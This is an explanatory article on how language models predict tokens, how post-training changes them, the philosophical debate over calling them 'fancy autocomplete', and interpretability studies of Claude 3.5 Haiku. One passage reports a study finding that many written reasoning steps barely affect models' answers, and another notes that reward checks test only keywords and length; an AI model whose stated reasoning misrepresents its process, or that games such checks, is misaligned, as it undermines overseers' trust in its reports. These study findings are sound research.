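# Fluency and correctness in language models, and whether "fancy autocomplete" describes them

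## How autocomplete and language models work

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. By repeating this step, it can produce sentences, essays and computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their prose is fluent and sounds authoritative whether or not it is true. People who want to play down what these models can do often call them "fancy autocomplete", after the keyboard feature that suggests the next word in a text message.

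The comparison to autocomplete has a real basis. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of an online course, Bergstrom and West ask readers for the last word of a sentence in which a horse and a cow return home to the ___. Most people answer "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West conclude that language models are autocomplete systems, similar in principle to the one on an iPhone but vastly more powerful. Whether they are *just* autocomplete is disputed, and the answer depends on how a model calculates its probabilities and what its developers do to it after it has learned to predict text.

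### Counting words on a phone keyboard

The classic keyboard predictor is a table of counts. A developer counts how often each word follows another in a large body of text, and the keyboard suggests the most common followers. Engineers call this an n-gram model, where n is the length of the sequences it counts. A bigram model counts pairs of words, and a trigram model counts triples. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (Chen, Suresh and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, reported that phone keyboards typically ran on such models because a key press should produce visible feedback within about 20 milliseconds, and on cheap phones the whole model had to fit in ten megabytes.

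*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a simple language model with a text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do". The model therefore gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I" and "do" a probability of 1/3, and a keyboard built on this text would offer "am" first. "Am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so after "am" the model gives "Sam" and the end of the sentence a probability of 1/2 each.

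Jurafsky and Martin also apply the same arithmetic to real text, counting word pairs in 9,332 sentences that people put to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley, California. "Want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the probability that the word after "want" is "to" is 0.66. The counts reflect some grammar, since a verb usually follows "to", and some local taste in food, since "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "English" does.

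A model that relies on this table can't take the whole sentence into account. Given "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a bigram model predicts the next word from "beautifully" alone. A trigram model uses the last two words, which is enough to produce a plausible phrase but not a plausible sentence. Jurafsky and Martin built a trigram model from 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. It generated a sentence that began "They also point to ninety nine point six billion dollars from two hundred" and went on to mention interest rates, Mexico and Brazil. Each short stretch sounds like financial news, but the sentence doesn't stay on one subject.

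Counting longer sequences improves prediction at first. A standard measure of prediction is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. On *Wall Street Journal* text, it fell from 962 for a model that used no preceding words to 170 with one preceding word and 109 with two. But most longer sequences never appear in the text being counted. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words and have a vocabulary of about 29,000, which allows some 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> different four-word sequences. Almost all of them have a count of zero. After "It cannot be", a four-word model of Shakespeare has only six possible continuations, and it produced "It cannot be but so", which is in *King John*. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences, because people keep writing new ones.

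### Computing probabilities from the whole text

A modern language model replaces the table with a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Software first cuts the incoming text into tokens. In English most tokens are whole words, but other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, the twelve German words of one Einstein title make 27 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of calculation, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

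This avoids the shortage of counts because the network doesn't have to find the exact preceding text in a table. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar lists of numbers, so what the network learns about "a hard decision" carries over to "a difficult decision", even if the second phrase never appeared in training. Current models can also take inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin, so a name on the first page of a report can still affect a word on the last.

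Phone keyboards have moved in the same direction. By 2022 the next-word predictor in Google's Gboard was a small neural network with a dictionary of 9,502 words, according to *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), a study that extracted the model from the app. The next year, Apple announced that the iPhone keyboard would use a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, as Fortune (2023) reported. The programmer Jack Cook examined that keyboard and found a model with about 34 million parameters and a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, according to Willison's summary in *A look at Apple’s new Transformer-powered predictive text model*. Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 12,000 times as many parameters. Autocomplete on a recent phone is therefore a very small language model, and the table of word counts that some people associate with autocomplete belongs to older keyboards.

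### Choosing a token

A program turns a language model's probabilities into text by picking one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", then "the" is clearly the most probable token in the next round. The loop continues until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

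Always taking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive prose, so most systems use sampling, which picks a token at random, giving each a chance equal to its probability. In the example, "your" would come up about 15 times in a hundred. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10, the four tokens become almost equally likely.

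The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the sample a user sees. A single answer, good or bad, is one sample, and the developer's choice of settings has influenced it.

### Learning to predict

The weights start out useless, and training sets them. Developers feed the network an existing document, and at each position the network gives its probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next.

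If the document continues "So long and thanks for all", the loss is −ln(0.44), or about 0.82, because the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44. Had the document continued with "that", which had a probability of 0.08, the loss would have been about 2.53. A probability of 1 for the true token gives a loss of zero. An algorithm calculates which direction to adjust each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts them all slightly. If later adjustments raise the probability of "all" to 0.60, its loss falls to 0.51. Training repeats this process across the whole collection of text, which for Llama 3.1 405B came to more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next.

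A network cannot reach a very low loss through grammar alone, because predicting some words takes other knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give several examples, including a sentence that ends with the square root of 4 and another that ends with the name of the woman who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, Virginia Woolf. A network that has learned such facts predicts these sentences better, so training favours weights that encode them. Training also favours weights that encode anything else that helps predict the documents, including the mistakes in them. The loss measures how well the predictions match the document, not whether the document is true, which is one cause of the falsehoods that models later state.

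### The base model

A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Given a question, it continues the text, often without answering. The journalist Kelsey Piper showed this in a 2026 article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", and added that this person won election to Congress in 1887. The output uses the vocabulary of a political history book, but the history is invented. Rutherford B. Hayes was president in 1880, and he did not resign.

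Piper then added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 again continued the prompt, this time with a story about a Mrs. Taylor, her sons and a letter from 1881. Claude, which has had all the later training, answered with a poem that names Hayes in its first line.

Piper says that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, which she chose because her laptop could run it. Her comparison changes both the size of the model and its later training, so it cannot separate their effects. Other evidence shows that the later training matters in its own right. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce examples from OpenAI's early work in which a GPT model, told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a similar instruction, to explain the theory of gravity. That is a reasonable next line on a worksheet or a list of essay topics.

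A base model may nonetheless contain the answer. If the prompt reads "Q: Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:", the text looks like one of the many question-and-answer lists on the web, and a good base model will give a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". This is evidence against Piper's further claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour of AI systems comes from the work done after prediction training. The base model already has much of the knowledge, but it doesn't reliably use it when somebody asks a question.

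### Post-training

Developers supply that tendency by training the same model further. They begin with instruction training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In one pair from Jurafsky and Martin's selection, the question is who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and in which field, and the response is "Marie Curie; Physics". The loss is the same as before but counts only the tokens of the response, so training raises the probability the model gives to the example response. The model also begins to follow kinds of instructions that were not in its training examples.

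In the next stage of training, the model generates two responses to one prompt, and a person, or sometimes another model, marks the better one. Training then makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. This rewards the preferred response, which can still be wrong. Jurafsky and Martin print a pair from a widely used dataset that answers whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response is just "Yes". The chosen one opens with an admission of not really knowing, followed by the false claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. Jurafsky and Martin observe that many chosen answers in such datasets are not very good, but that the training seems to help anyway as long as they are better than the rejected ones.

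A further stage of training uses problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem asks how much seed a man uses if he feeds the birds half a cup every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February. The model writes out a solution, and if its answer matches the correct one, 90 cups, it receives a reward that makes similar solutions more probable. The reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste, and this training is especially useful for teaching models to write out their reasoning in steps. However, it rewards only what the program checks. Some exercises ask for an essay with certain keywords and more than thirty sentences, and the program checks the keywords and length but not the essay's claims.

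Lin argues that instruction training and training on ratings alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so post-training is not just a filter over an unchanged predictor. The finished model still produces one token at a time, by the same loop, but its probabilities no longer estimate how a web page would continue. They lean towards the kinds of responses that example-writers and raters favoured and that checking programs passed.

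### The deployed system

The product that people use adds text to what the user types. The company places its own text, the system prompt, before the user's; Claude's runs to thousands of tokens. Software may also store notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. These additions change the text from which the network computes its probabilities, but not the network's weights.

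Search and other tools work through the text as well. The model generates a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, a model is asked what, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was designed for. It searches for the Apple Remote and gets a result that mentions a program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails and returns a list of similar titles. The model then requests "Front Row (software)" and gets a page with the answer, which is the function keys of a keyboard.

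Such additions can matter as much as the model. Lin reports that adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 percent on FreshQA, a set of factual questions.

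## What people mean by "fancy autocomplete"

People call language models "fancy autocomplete", "spicy autocomplete", "word guessers" or "stochastic parrots", and they don't all mean the same thing. The phrases can express four separate claims: about the form of the output, the training, the process inside the model, and what the model can do. The claims about output and training are largely true. The claims about process and ability don't follow from them and need their own evidence.

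### Four claims in one phrase

As a description of the output, "autocomplete" is accurate, because a chatbot still produces its answer one token at a time after post-training.

As a description of training, it is accurate for a base model, but for a chatbot it leaves out all the post-training.

Some people make a stronger claim, that the model finds the next word from associations between words, much as an old phone keyboard did with its table of counts, and that nothing inside it corresponds to the subject of the text, a plan or a calculation. Researchers can't settle this from the output alone and have to look inside the model. A program that calculates the digits of pi, for example, prints the same digits as one that reads them from a stored list.

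Others mean that the model's abilities are limited. Autocomplete saves typing but doesn't solve problems, so on this view a fancier version will produce better-sounding text and still fail at anything that takes thought. Anyone can test this by giving a model a hard task and checking the result.

Tyler Austin Harper combined several of these claims in a 2025 Atlantic article arguing that AI is a con. In a passage Kelsey Piper quotes in The Argument, he wrote that language models produce text by making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word, not by thinking. The phrase fairly describes the models' output, but that description doesn't support his claim that the process involves no thinking. According to Piper, Harper has also kept promoting the article as a reply to predictions that AI will soon transform employment, which are predictions about ability. She calls this kind of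 writing "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for claims about climate change that are rarely false as worded but leave readers with a false picture.

The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that the label also affects what people expect of the systems. If everyone believed that chatbots only predict tokens, it would be hard to see how chatbots could be dangerous, or why anyone should blame them for biased answers. People apply a higher standard to a system that gives advice.

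### The dismissive argument

Written out in full, the argument from "it predicts the next token" to "it can't do much" has four steps:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Anything that only predicts the next token keeps track only of which words go together.
3. Anything that keeps track only of which words go together grasps nothing of what the words are about.
4. Anything that grasps nothing of what words are about has only shallow abilities.

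If all four steps are true, language models have only shallow abilities. Critics seldom defend all of them. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and the best-known critic, has focused on the link between words and meaning. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) described a language model as a model of "the distribution of word forms in text". She granted that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, but said such a model has "nothing like understanding".

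### Whether a model only predicts

Grzankowski and colleagues question the claim that a language model only predicts tokens. The model runs on arithmetic, so a critic could go further and say that it only crunches numbers. The philosophers think nobody is tempted to say this because developers adjusted the numbers until the model predicted tokens well, which made predicting tokens the purpose of the arithmetic. But developers then kept adjusting the same numbers until the model answered questions, gave advice and told jokes. If training can turn a number cruncher into a token predictor, further training can turn it into a system that answers questions.

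They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the manufacturer started to sell it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it, so it is now a toy. WD-40 began as a fluid for driving water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have left the basic product largely unchanged, so Grzankowski and colleagues still classify it as a water displacer, though one that lubricates well. On their account, a new use changes a product's function only if the maker then develops the product for that use. Chatbots are more like Play-Doh, because their developers have done this.

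This is a good argument about what a chatbot is for, but it doesn't show how a chatbot works or how well, since a badly made toy is still a toy. By the same test, a base model that correctly answers a well-worded prompt is still a mere predictor. A product's official function is a poor guide to what it can do. WD-40, for example, was developed to displace water, but it also loosens stiff hinges. The fact that developers first built a model to predict text is likewise a poor reason to infer a limit on its ability.

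Other writers base their argument on later training without using the theory of functions. Dean Ball wrote in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) that language models since ChatGPT had used techniques that "combust the notion of pure next-word prediction of Internet text". Piper makes the same case by comparing GPT-2 with Claude. In The Argument, she also argues that a chatbot that could only produce the most likely next token couldn't write grammatical English that is as surprising as possible, which chatbots can do when asked. She concludes that prediction is a capacity a chatbot has, and can even use backwards, rather than a description of what it is.

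A commenter on Piper's article replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of its production. The commenter added that later training and then hidden prompts shift the distribution of predictions, but almost all the information was already in the base model. The commenter is right about the mechanism, which also explains the surprising text Piper asked about, because odd words are the likely continuation after a request for something unpredictable.

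But "prediction" means something different after post-training. A base model's probabilities are estimates of how a document continues, and anyone who has the document can check them. After post-training, there is often no document to check against, and a probability of 0.9 for a token just describes how likely the system is to write that token. In that sense, any program that uses some randomness to write text has a distribution over next tokens, whether it writes gibberish or correct proofs. So the claim that later training "only" shifts the distribution doesn't imply any limit on how much the text can improve.

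Some defenders point instead to the steps that "reasoning models" write out before they answer, which are weaker evidence than they look. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. They found that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. A reader therefore can't treat the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. The finding also doesn't show that the model relied on word association, since some process in the network still produced the answers.

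Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, had written that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does, at a fundamental level, is predict sequences. He had also written that many tasks that demand intelligence in people "can be reduced to next-token prediction". Grzankowski and colleagues took him as a leading example of the view they oppose. Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* and wished he had written "cast as" instead of "reduced to". Somebody can cast a chess problem as next-token prediction by writing out the position in letters and numbers and leaving a blank for the best move, but this doesn't make the chess any easier.

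Shanahan was mainly asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. A bare language model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, such as a conversational agent that takes turns with a user. If the user asks whether a pot is full, that agent can't look. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot can find out more about the world and change what they do as a result. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each of these additions.

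Lin also distinguishes the model from the deployed system, citing GeneGPT, which connects a language model called Codex to online databases of genetic information. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin points out that the tools change the system but leave the predictor unchanged. So even a critic who is right that the model only predicts tokens can be wrong about the product people use.

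### Whether prediction takes more than word associations

Predicting the next token well can require more than keeping track of which words go together. Suppose a language model processes a new detective novel up to the last page, where the detective gathers the suspects and announces that the murderer is ___. Word associations are enough to predict that a name comes next, and perhaps that it is a suspect's name. To give the right name a high probability, the model has to follow the plot and combine the clues about who had the key, who lied about the train and who stood to inherit.

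The loss formula from training shows how much identifying the murderer would lower a model's loss. A model that can't tell which of eight suspects did it gives each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of about 2.08. A model that gives the murderer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. But this reduction comes at a single token, so in a novel of 100,000 tokens it lowers the average loss by only 0.00002. The plot also affects many other tokens, such as what a character who has seen the will says to one who hasn't, so following it can lower the loss in more places than the last page. Still, a model could predict most of the book well and miss the murderer, or use a shortcut such as naming the least suspicious character. The thought experiment shows that predicting text can require following a story, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model follows one.

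It also shows that "which words go together" is ambiguous. In a narrow sense, the phrase describes a keyboard's table of word pairs and triples, but not a modern network, which calculates from the whole preceding text. In a broad sense, it covers every regularity in text, including that detectives' conclusions fit the clues and that correct sums add up. A predictor may well be limited to such regularities, but they make up a large part of what people know.

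Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that dismissing language models as fancy autocomplete confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, but somebody doing a maths problem is thinking about maths, not about sex or how a correct answer will lead to good grades, a job and eventually children. Likewise, Alexander says, training optimised a network to predict tokens, but the steps inside it need not be about which token tends to follow which.

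Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the company that designs the model, not to the training. He draws a closer parallel with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. In his simplified example, a child learns addition partly because only addition lets the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". On this theory, people would be predictors in much the same sense as language models.

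The argument works even if that theory of the brain is wrong, because the example of evolution is enough to show that you can't infer a process from the objective it achieves. Alexander also suggests that a model probably contains a picture of the world like a person's, but this is a guess about the process. The evidence he offers comes from research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is one narrow task.

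Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument is about explanation. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and useless on how to whisk an egg. They compare the "fancy autocomplete" label to the gene's-eye view of evolution, popularised by Richard Dawkins, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. Some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves, even though the copies disrupt the genome that contains them. To explain this, a biologist has to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the element. Similarly, they argue, a model assembles its answers from tokens, but an account of the assembly leaves out the larger structure that makes a paragraph an answer to a question.

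A defender of "fancy autocomplete" can reply that the baseball and baking models just had different training texts. A table of word counts from baseball books wouldn't help with baking either. Grzankowski and colleagues also say that a model has learned a complex network of associations among tokens, which is not far from what the critics say. Their argument shows that "it predicts tokens" explains very little about any particular answer, but not that a better explanation has to go beyond associations.

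### Whether a system trained on text can learn meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-developed case against understanding in language models, using an argument about an octopus. The paper defines form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. It defines meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, specifically a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" has an intention about an actual window, and a listener who understands can tell what that intention is.

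In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, he has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller conclude that he never learned meaning, because he had only form to learn from. They also conclude that A accepted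 the reply about the catapult because she did all the work of making sense of it. People are used to text that comes from someone with something to communicate, and they interpret it accordingly.

This argument depends partly on how one defines meaning. If meaning is a link to something outside language, it is hard to see how a model could get that link from training data that contains only language. Other theorists hold that much of a word's meaning comes from how it combines with other words. Grzankowski and colleagues think much of the dispute depends on how convincing one finds that theory.

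The rest of Bender and Koller's argument is a prediction about behaviour. They expected any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and when they gave GPT-2 the message about the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" But GPT-2 was a weak model, and the octopus has seen only two people's messages, while a current model's training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and levers. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly form new intentions about a changing world and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would follow if he could only memorise, but a system that works out general rules from its examples doesn't need a list of every case. The argument therefore depends on what kind of process the training produces.

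Bender and Koller's claim is also narrower than the later slogans. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. They say their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension tests, because those tests specify how pieces of text relate to each other. They also argue that a model that has seen only the text of Java programs can't learn what the programs do. But colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the output it should produce, and Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to identify and interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning.

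Developers now train models on images as well as text, and reward them for answers that a program confirms are correct. By Bender and Koller's standard, these models have had more than form to learn from, though that doesn't show how much they have learned from the images and rewards.

Calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", where stochastic means random, implies that it doesn't know what its words mean. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021). A parrot that says "Polly wants a cracker" produces words that people can interpret, without knowing what they mean. "Next-token predictor" doesn't carry the same implication, because, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, a mechanism for predicting words might in principle use their meanings to do it. Real parrots also mimic sounds rather than predict words. So a person can consistently accept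 that a chatbot predicts tokens and deny that it is a parrot.

According to Lin, the 2021 paper was a broad critique of the scale of language models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. The claim about meaning was only one part, but it became a general theory of language models when people repeated the phrase without the rest of the critique.

### Whether a system without understanding must be shallow

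Language models could have considerable abilities even if they understand nothing in Bender and Koller's sense. Bender and Gebru wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which leaves open how many tasks those are. If manipulating form is enough to write a working program, models could do a great deal within that limit.

Bender and Koller considered a case of this kind. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever became as accurate as ones trained on translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion that form can't teach meaning. But they could keep the conclusion, they added, by accepting that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. Accurate translation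 is a demanding task, so anyone who accepts this can no longer infer from a system's lack of understanding that its abilities are shallow.

They did have evidence that some early successes relied on shortcuts. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Then researchers added examples with one piece of the argument negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and the score fell to chance. Testers of any model need to rule out such shortcuts. But this result can't show that later models succeed in the same way, so each success has to be tested separately.

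Piper suspects that token prediction often isn't the critics' real reason for denying that chatbots are intelligent. Some people define intelligence so that it requires a body or consciousness. A chatbot may well fail to meet such a definition, but it would fail however it produced its text, so token prediction is irrelevant to the objection. The definition also doesn't help predict what the system will do. In The Argument, Piper describes how a video game she was modifying crashed. Claude found her screenshot of the error message, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it while she did her job. Harper could deny that this took intelligence and still accept that the fix worked.

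Lin describes the underlying mistake as confusing competence, the ability to do a task reliably, with agency, which involves beliefs, desires and intentions. Some people infer a mind from fluent conversation, while others conclude that the system merely shuffles symbols because it lacks a human-like mind.

Lin finds traces of the second mistake in publishers' rules. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats linguistic and scientific plausibility as opposed, and ignores systems that search the literature and check their results. The objection seems harsh, because the association claims only that models *can* produce such content, which is true and which an author who relies on a chatbot needs to know.

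### Human-like language and misplaced trust

Even people who think highly of language models might have a practical reason to prefer deflating language. Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that human-like descriptions encourage misplaced trust and over-reliance. They object to words for thinking, such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating", and to words for conversation, such as "told", which implies that a chatbot meant to communicate. They also object to sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students", which leave out the people who build and use the system and should answer for its results.

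The complaint is old. Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he ought to prove. McDermott suggested naming the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. He used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names like "UNDERSTAND".

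This case applies to weak and capable models alike, because users can trust either too much. It depends on how people react to words, and Lin cites some evidence for this from user studies in which human-like cues in an interface changed people's judgements of accuracy and risk.

Piper gives nearly the opposite advice. She says that for almost any task on a computer, people will best predict Claude's behaviour by expecting it to do what a very smart and motivated person would do. One of her readers called this hyperbolic and asked whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book flights and hotels for a trip.

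Picturing a language model as a smart person or as a phone keyboard leads to mistakes. A smart person who explains a subject clearly usually knows it, so a user who imagines one is likely to trust a fluent answer too readily. A user who imagines a phone keyboard will expect failure on tasks that current systems do well, and may overlook the harm that a capable system could do. Bender and Inie propose asking what a model is "good for", including who is using it and to do what, instead of what it is "good at". To answer that, a user needs to know how often the system gets the task right, which can't be learned from either comparison.

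## What happens inside a model as it writes

Researchers at Anthropic ran the most detailed test of the claim that a language model finds its next word by association alone. They traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company released in October 2024. In the cases they managed to trace, the model calculated things that appeared nowhere in its text, such as which state a city is in, how many characters a line already held, and which word would end a line of verse.

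### Finding a feature and changing it

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single unit of the network typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

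Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second network to imitate parts of the model. This second network had 30 million features, only a few of which were active at any time. The researchers labelled a feature by reading passages that activated it. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.

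Such a graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activations while it was processing the prompt. They could suppress a feature by pushing it below zero, or inject a feature they had found with another prompt. If the "Texas" feature helps produce an answer, changing it should change the answer predictably.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Researchers can often train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's activations, but the model may not use that fact. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no plan.

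An experiment with the board game Othello combined both methods. Researchers trained a small network only to predict legal moves, without giving it the rules or a board. A probe could read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the first probes were so complex that they might have computed the position themselves instead of reading it from the network. But *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites later work that found the board with a simpler kind of probe and could still change the network's moves by editing the board.

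### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph suggested that it took an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more probable. The model may also have memorised a link between the two cities.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it produced something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the California features, and substituted them for the Texas features as the model processed the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain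 this, because Dallas was still in the prompt.

The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, the kind of shortcut critics describe. Haiku used both routes at once, so word association was only part of how it answered.

Some features do the same job in several languages, so they aren't tied to one language's words. This makes it less plausible that the "Texas" feature is just the word "Texas" in another form. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the shared part of the calculation, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The replacement needed about four times its normal strength to work.

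### Deciding where a line ends

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. A model trained on such documents has to predict the line breaks as well as the words, and knowing which words usually go together helps little with that. If the Gettysburg Address is set with at most 40 characters to a line, its opening words, "Four score and seven years ago our", use 34 and leave six. The next word, "fathers", needs eight, counting the space before it, so the correct next token is a line break. The model has to work out these lengths from a series of token numbers, because it can't see how full the line is as a person can.

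*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Early layers add up token lengths to get the position in the current line, and the model infers the line width from earlier lines. It uses the two to estimate how many characters remain, then compares that with the length of the word it is likely to produce next. Ten features with overlapping ranges represent the position. For example, one responds between about 35 and 55 characters into a line, and another between 45 and 65. By the third line, Haiku gave line breaks a high probability in the right places on test passages with widths from 15 to 150 characters.

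The researchers then removed the part of the activations that carried the character count. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break, but not elsewhere. In one prompt the current line was 42 characters long, and replacing the activations for that count with those for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. The counting is approximate, and some strings of characters disrupt it, an effect the researchers compare to visual illusions. Still, it is a calculation about page layout that training produced by rewarding only correct next tokens. This illustrates Scott Alexander's point that a training objective doesn't determine the steps a network uses to meet it.

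### Choosing a rhyme before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

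When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same changes at any other token had no effect. The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the ending, making "like" more probable because a comparison is a convenient way to bring a rabbit into a line about hunger. Without those features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

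The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. It had followed a first line about moonlight with one about a peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other results were less natural, such as a poem about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green".

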